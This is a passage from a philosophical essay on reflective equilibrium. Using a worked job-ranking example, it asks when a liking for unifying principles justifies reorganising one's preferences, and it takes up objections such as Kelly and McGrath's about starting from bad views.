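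A higher-order value favours reorganisation only if it is about the job seeker's preferences taken together. Haret and Wallner credit the economist Amartya Sen with suggesting that people can understand conflicts among their preferences by ranking them. They apply this idea to single comparisons, such as "archive over bakery". The job seeker could also rank whole orderings of the jobs and prefer one that follows from a principle, perhaps because she wants to be able to explain her choices to other people or suspects that her exceptions are usually excuses.

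Suppose she considers ranking her four jobs by pay, which puts the dockyard first, then the clinic, the bakery and the archive. This reverses "archive over bakery", which has an importance of 10, and also "bakery over clinic" and "bakery over dockyard", which have an importance of 1 each. She loses 12, whereas her best repairs lose 2. If following one principle is worth *u* to her, ranking by pay is better only when

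12 − *u* < 2, or *u* > 10.

So she would have to care more about acting on one principle than about her strongest preference. She makes the two minor reversals only for the sake of the principle, since consistency doesn't require them.

The calculation assumes that none of her best repairs follows from a principle, but one of them does. The order archive, bakery, clinic, dockyard is alphabetical, and it loses 2 because it reverses only "clinic over archive" and "dockyard over archive". If she wanted unity for its own sake, she could get it from alphabetical order and lose no more than a minimal repair requires.

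She would probably laugh at this suggestion, because she wants a principle that picks out something worth caring about. Pay may well be worth caring about, but if she cared about it that much, we would expect to see it in her comparisons, and the strongest of them ranks the worst-paid job above a better-paid one. She should be careful not to count the attraction of money as part of the value of being principled.

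If the jobs also happened to get noisier in alphabetical order, she could adopt the principle of preferring quiet work. This would break the tie between her four best repairs without her giving up anything more. A preference for principles can therefore be a reason to choose a small repair as well as a large one.

She might also hope to avoid further repairs by adopting a principle. Suppose each new job she hears about has a one in four chance of creating another circle, and repairing each circle means a loss of 2. If ranking by pay prevented every circle, it would avoid an average loss of 0.5 per new job. That would outweigh the extra loss of 10 only if she expected to hear of more than 20 new jobs.

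Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that her feelings about new jobs will match her principle. If she falls in love with a badly paid job in a bookshop, she will have to give up either the job or the principle. A principle saves the most trouble when a person has no strong feelings about future cases. Someone choosing among hundreds of similar insurance policies has a much better reason to adopt a simple rule than someone choosing where to work.

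### Giving up the liking for unity

The job seeker's liking for unity is one of her values, so it has no special authority over the preferences it would overturn. After reflection, she might decide to care less about it. Some moral philosophers, called anti-theorists, think ethics should be local and practical and not aim for a system of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when everything else in reflective equilibrium is open to revision, it isn't clear why the demand for principles should be exempt. It also cites a definition, from the index of one of Rawls's later books, that requires only that a person's judgements "at all levels of generality" fit together. An anti-theorist could meet that requirement with many particular judgements and no principles.

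In the formal model, the agent can't change her mind about unity, because the weights stay fixed throughout. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each agent is free to set her own. They note that if agents are free to set them, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary.

Letting the agent revise her weights would not remove the difficulty, since she would need a standard for choosing new ones. If she used the present score, she would usually approve of the weights she already has, as the violinist did. An objectivist can say that those weights may still reflect a mistake about how unified morality is. On a subjectivist view, unity matters only as much as the agent values it, and she should reorganise her values only as far as that justifies.

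This doesn't make a liking for unity suspect. The preference for the archive over the bakery is just as open to revision, and nobody concludes that the job seeker should ignore it. But a person about to give up many strong preferences for a principle has reason to check first that her enthusiasm for it will last. If that enthusiasm fades a year later, she will have neither the preferences nor anything she values in their place.

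### Careful reflection from a bad start

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise an objection that applies to both small and large repairs. A person who starts with terrible views can adjust them with great care and still end up with terrible views. Suppose a man judges, calmly and confidently, that morality requires people to kill at random. The standard account counts this as a considered judgement. He can reach equilibrium by adjusting his other views to fit it, but it is hard to believe that he is then justified in accepting the result.

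One remedy is to admit only judgements that are already justified. Most defenders of the method reject this, because they think reflection should determine which judgements are justified. Someone who filtered the judgements in advance would need moral and epistemic standards, and these might conflict with the theories she would accept after considering all the arguments.

Defenders also reply that the objection applies mainly to the narrow version. In the wide version, the man has to consider every relevant argument and make his judgement about killing cohere with everything else he believes, including his beliefs about other people's lives. This would probably change most people's minds, but it might not change his if he is committed enough. The encyclopedia accepts this and compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can apparently follow scientific procedure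 and still reach unreasonable conclusions. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, concedes that a conscientious search for equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a person is justified in accepting the principles she reaches.

The method also does not reliably lead people to the same equilibrium. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled communities in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium, and found that it was still surprisingly difficult for members to converge on a small number of equilibria. Like the holders of two equally coherent systems of belief, people in different equilibria may have no shared way to decide between their positions.

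Reorganisation is riskier than small repair when the starting point is bad. A man who has organised his life around ruining a rival's family already has one principle that covers his work, his savings and his friendships. If he also feels sorry for the rival's children, his values conflict. A small repair would be to spare the children and carry on hating their father. If he insists on a single principle, he might extend his pity to the whole family and give up the feud, or he might train himself out of pity altogether. Either change would unify his values, but if he cares most about the feud, his present values favour getting rid of the pity.
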